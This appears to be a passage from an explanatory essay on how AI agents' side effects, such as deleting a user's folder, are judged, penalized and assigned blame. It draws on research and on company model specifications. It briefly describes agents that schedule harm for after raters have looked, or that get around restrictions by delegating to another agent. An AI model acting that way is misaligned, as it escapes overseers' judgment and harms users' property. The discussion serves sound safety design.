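Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent ask a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change, choosing the most informative questions. For example, if every good plan leaves the folder alone, the agent doesn't need to ask about it. But if the best plan deletes the folder and the next best deletes a cache, asking about the folder could change what the agent does. Because the agent gets the owner's permission before acting, this method distinguishes deletions she wants from those she doesn't.

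Shah and colleagues infer what people care about from the current state of the world, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a disk's owner has kept one folder for five years while deleting everything else, she probably wants it. The agent can get this evidence without asking her, but it can mislead. She may have forgotten the folder, and a valuable folder she created this morning has no such history to show that she wants it.

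Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein learn a separate reward function that penalizes side effects. They replace λ with a limit on how much task reward the agent may give up to do well on this second function. If the best plan earns 10 and the limit is 5%, the agent can choose any plan that earns at least 9.5. It will spare the folder if it can still earn 9.6, but not if the most it can earn that way is 9.4, however valuable the folder is. An agent with a subtracted penalty will give up more reward to avoid a greater harm. A fixed limit therefore suits mild side effects much better than disasters.

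These methods learn what the agent may change or how much people mind a change. They could stop the folder's penalty from depending on nine irrelevant goals. They wouldn't by themselves settle what to do about a loss that would have happened anyway, because people can agree on a folder's value and still disagree about who destroyed it.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Raters often see a record soon after the agent finishes. If the agent has scheduled a job to delete the folder next week, the folder is still there when they answer, and only a rater who reads the record carefully will object. Training on such ratings encourages harm that happens late or out of sight. Inaction rollouts handle this case better because they simulate the following week. A designer who prefers human judgment could show raters the simulation or wait a week before asking them.

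Waiting until the outcome is known before asking people also affects their answers. In the earlier study by Wu and colleagues, causal ratings followed what people could see in hindsight and had little to do with forecasts. Cushman found that whether harm occurred strongly affected blame. So an agent that takes a 10% risk of destroying the folder might get a blame rating of 80 if the folder is destroyed and 10 if it survives.

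Treating two people so differently because of luck is hard to defend, but training can average the luck out. An agent that meets the same risk many times learns from the mean, which is 17 in this example. Hindsight ratings can therefore be useful for training even when individual ratings are unfair. But if disasters are so rare that none occurs in the sample, the agent learns to treat a one-in-a-million risk as harmless, even if the loss would be enormous.

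Another possibility is to judge an agent by what it should have known or reported. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a formula for decisions that an AI makes alone when it is confident and passes to a human reviewer when it isn't. They start from the increase in the chance of a bad outcome:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′))

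Here policy a uses the AI with a human reviewer, and policy a′ leaves every decision to humans. If the AI system grades 8% of essays wrongly and human graders would get 5% wrong, δ is 0.03. Qi and colleagues then reduce this blame if the AI makes grading cheaper. So far, this is a but-for test that measures the degree of blame, with human work as the default.

Qi and colleagues depart from that test when they assign responsibility for a particular mistake. If the AI referred the essay to a human and the human got it wrong, the human is responsible. If the AI graded the essay without referring it, the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism are responsible, even if a human would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues justify this by arguing that a trustworthy AI should consider asking for help whenever that might prevent a mistake.

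The rule is easy to apply to the folder example. An agent that didn't mention the scheduled job would be responsible for its silence, even if the owner was asleep and would have missed the warning. If it did warn her, it would not be responsible for what she then decided. This is a standard for designers to adopt, not a measurement of what people think. But it gives the agent credit for warning the owner, and a warning is hard to fake and useful even when the agent has misjudged what she wants.

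### When a language model does the rating

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so designers often use a language model instead. The scores in Overman and Bayati's penalty, for example, come from overseers that can be smaller language models. A language model is a good substitute for human raters only if it assigns responsibility for the same reasons people do.

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested this in *Actual or counterfactual?* by giving ten language models stories that psychologists had already used with human participants. In the stories, two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength, the greatest force they could exert, and an effort, the share of that strength they use. A contestant's force is their strength times their effort, and the lift succeeds if the two forces add up to at least the weight of the box. The models rated each contestant's credit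 or blame from 0 to 10.

For example, suppose the box weighs 10. One contestant has a strength of 10 and uses 40% of it, while the other has a strength of 5 and uses 80%. Each exerts a force of 4, so the lift fails, and a judge who considers only force will blame them equally. But the stronger contestant tried half as hard, and the lift would have succeeded if they had used 60% of their strength. Full effort from the weaker one would not have been enough.

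Xiang and colleagues compared the ratings with seven theories. Three were based on a contestant's actual force, strength or effort, and three on how much more or less effort one or both contestants could have made. The seventh combined actual and possible effort, and it best fit people's ratings. Force alone best explained the ratings from seven of the ten language models, including all four Llama models from Meta.

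The difference appeared mainly when the lift failed, since all ten models agreed well with people about successful lifts. Larger models generally came closer to people's judgments of failed lifts than smaller ones from the same company, although force usually remained the best explanation. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

A judge with this bias would be weakest on the cases that matter most for side effects, because those cases, such as a lost folder, are failures. It would blame an agent that ran a deletion command, but might overlook one that ignored the job when it could have cancelled it with a single command, since ignoring a job takes no force. This is only a guess about how the bias would carry over, because lifting a box is very different from running a server. A designer can check by giving the judge pairs of records in which both agents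 did equally little but one could have prevented much more harm.

### What companies tell their models

AI companies also write down how their models should behave, and these documents adopt several of the distinctions that the formulas leave out.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting harm that the user might not have meant to allow. It lists deleting a user's files as a side effect and makes no exception for files that were about to disappear anyway. Models should prefer changes they can easily undo themselves to changes that the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, they should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. For example, if a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, the model should offer to archive them instead.

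The concern with reversibility resembles relative reachability, unlike the concern with surprise, which depends on what the user expected. The same deletion can therefore be acceptable for one user and a violation for another. OpenAI makes these expectations more definite by requiring a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and model about which goals the model may pursue and which side effects are acceptable. Any agent the model delegates work to must keep to the same scope.

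This rule is probably stricter about rescue than people would be. It forbids a model to act outside its scope even when that seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agent in case 5 had permission only to clear logs, it should apparently not cancel the job. But it could tell the owner and ask for permission, which an absolute-difference penalty would discourage.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. People also mention foreseeability when they explain whom they blame, but a comparison of two states doesn't account for it separately.

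The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which users and developers can override explicitly. He regrets the change, though he reports a view that it makes no practical difference. The change fits how people judge a deletion that the owner requested. But a user may waive the rule without realizing what the agent will do, or when the files belong to someone else.

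Two of the additions Mowshowitz describes apply to the folder. The first is that models should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent would not be allowed to get the folder deleted by making a vague request to another agent. The second is that models should not treat a prediction of what a user will decide as a decision the user has already made. An inaction baseline does something similar when it reduces the penalty for early deletion because the owner would probably not have stopped the job.

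Anthropic calls its constitution for its Claude models the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. The constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone told it to do. People made the same distinction in the bank stories. The constitution also generally treats harm that Claude does directly as worse than harm that happens through another person's free choice.

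Distinguishing direct harm from other people's choices reduces the problem of clinginess, because a colleague who deletes her folder after a truthful answer about disk space has made her own choice. But the distinction doesn't settle how free her choice must be. If the agent left something out of its answer, people might disagree about whether it was responsible. People also gave Adam nearly half the blame for the attack he told Ben to carry out.

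A model may not follow written rules. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall on OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec. The tests cover many subjects, including honesty and sensitive conversations, so the overall score doesn't show how often a model would delete something it shouldn't. OpenAI's training for GPT-5.3-Codex was closer to the folder example, because it reinforced the model for leaving a simulated user's conflicting edits alone. It taught the model to distinguish its own work from someone else's, which is a norm about ownership rather than a measure of how much has changed.

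But training on particular cases may not teach a general lesson. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced its misbehaviour on that test, but not on separate automated audits. Training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour more broadly. An agent trained on thousands of rated folder deletions might likewise learn to be careful with folders but not with databases. A designer could check this by collecting human ratings of both kinds of deletion, training the agent only on the folder ratings, and testing it on the database ones.
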